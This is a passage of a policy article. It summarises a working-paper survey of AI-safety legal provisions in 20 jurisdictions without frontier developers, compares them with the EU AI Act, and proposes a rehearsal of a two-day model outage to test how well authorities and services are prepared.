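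### What twenty jurisdictions do

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 "AI middle-powers", their term for jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier of AI. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. The researchers recorded each legal provision separately, as of 30 July 2026, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting serious incidents.

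The coverage is broad. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas and 11 address all four, though only five have more than one provision in each area. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

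Where duties exist, they mostly bind the firms that use, buy or distribute AI, and four in five of the institutions in charge already existed for other purposes. The AI Act takes almost the reverse approach to systemic risk. A health ministry or bank supervisor may have a good idea of the dependencies in its sector, but it cannot make a foreign company test its model. The AI Office can require those tests, but it lacks a health ministry's knowledge of hospitals.

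The survey is a working paper that counts provisions without measuring whether they work. Its headline figures also combine assessments of what a model can do with assessments of who depends on it, so they cannot show that any country has solved the problem. They do show that the EU's duties on developers are unusual, which makes those duties more valuable to everyone else. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that providers will apply the Code's safety measures worldwide because making a different model for each market would cost too much. A safeguard inside a model would then protect a hospital in Nairobi as well as one in Lyon, while a backup plan in Lyon would protect only Lyon.

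### What would settle the dispute

A rehearsal could test whether the current duties are enough. The AI Office and the authorities for health, finance and network security would choose one widely used model and suppose it becomes unavailable for two days. They would predict which services would stop, and in what order, using only the information that existing laws give them. A sample of hospitals, banks and water companies would then switch to their backup arrangements for a few hours, starting with systems where a mistake would hurt nobody.

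If the authorities predicted the failures well and most services coped, the current mix of laws would be working, however the Act defines systemic risk, and critics would have little left to object to. If the authorities failed to foresee large groups of affected services, the EU would need a register of dependence on AI models, like the one DORA created for finance. If they predicted the failures correctly but the hospitals still had to close, the problem would be that users had not prepared, and heavier duties on model providers would not fix that.

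The rehearsal should also have the provider predict, from its own records, which services would be affected. Giving the provider a duty to assess dependence would make sense if it could name most of them, but a provider that could name only a handful of cloud companies could not carry out that duty, even under threat of a large fine.
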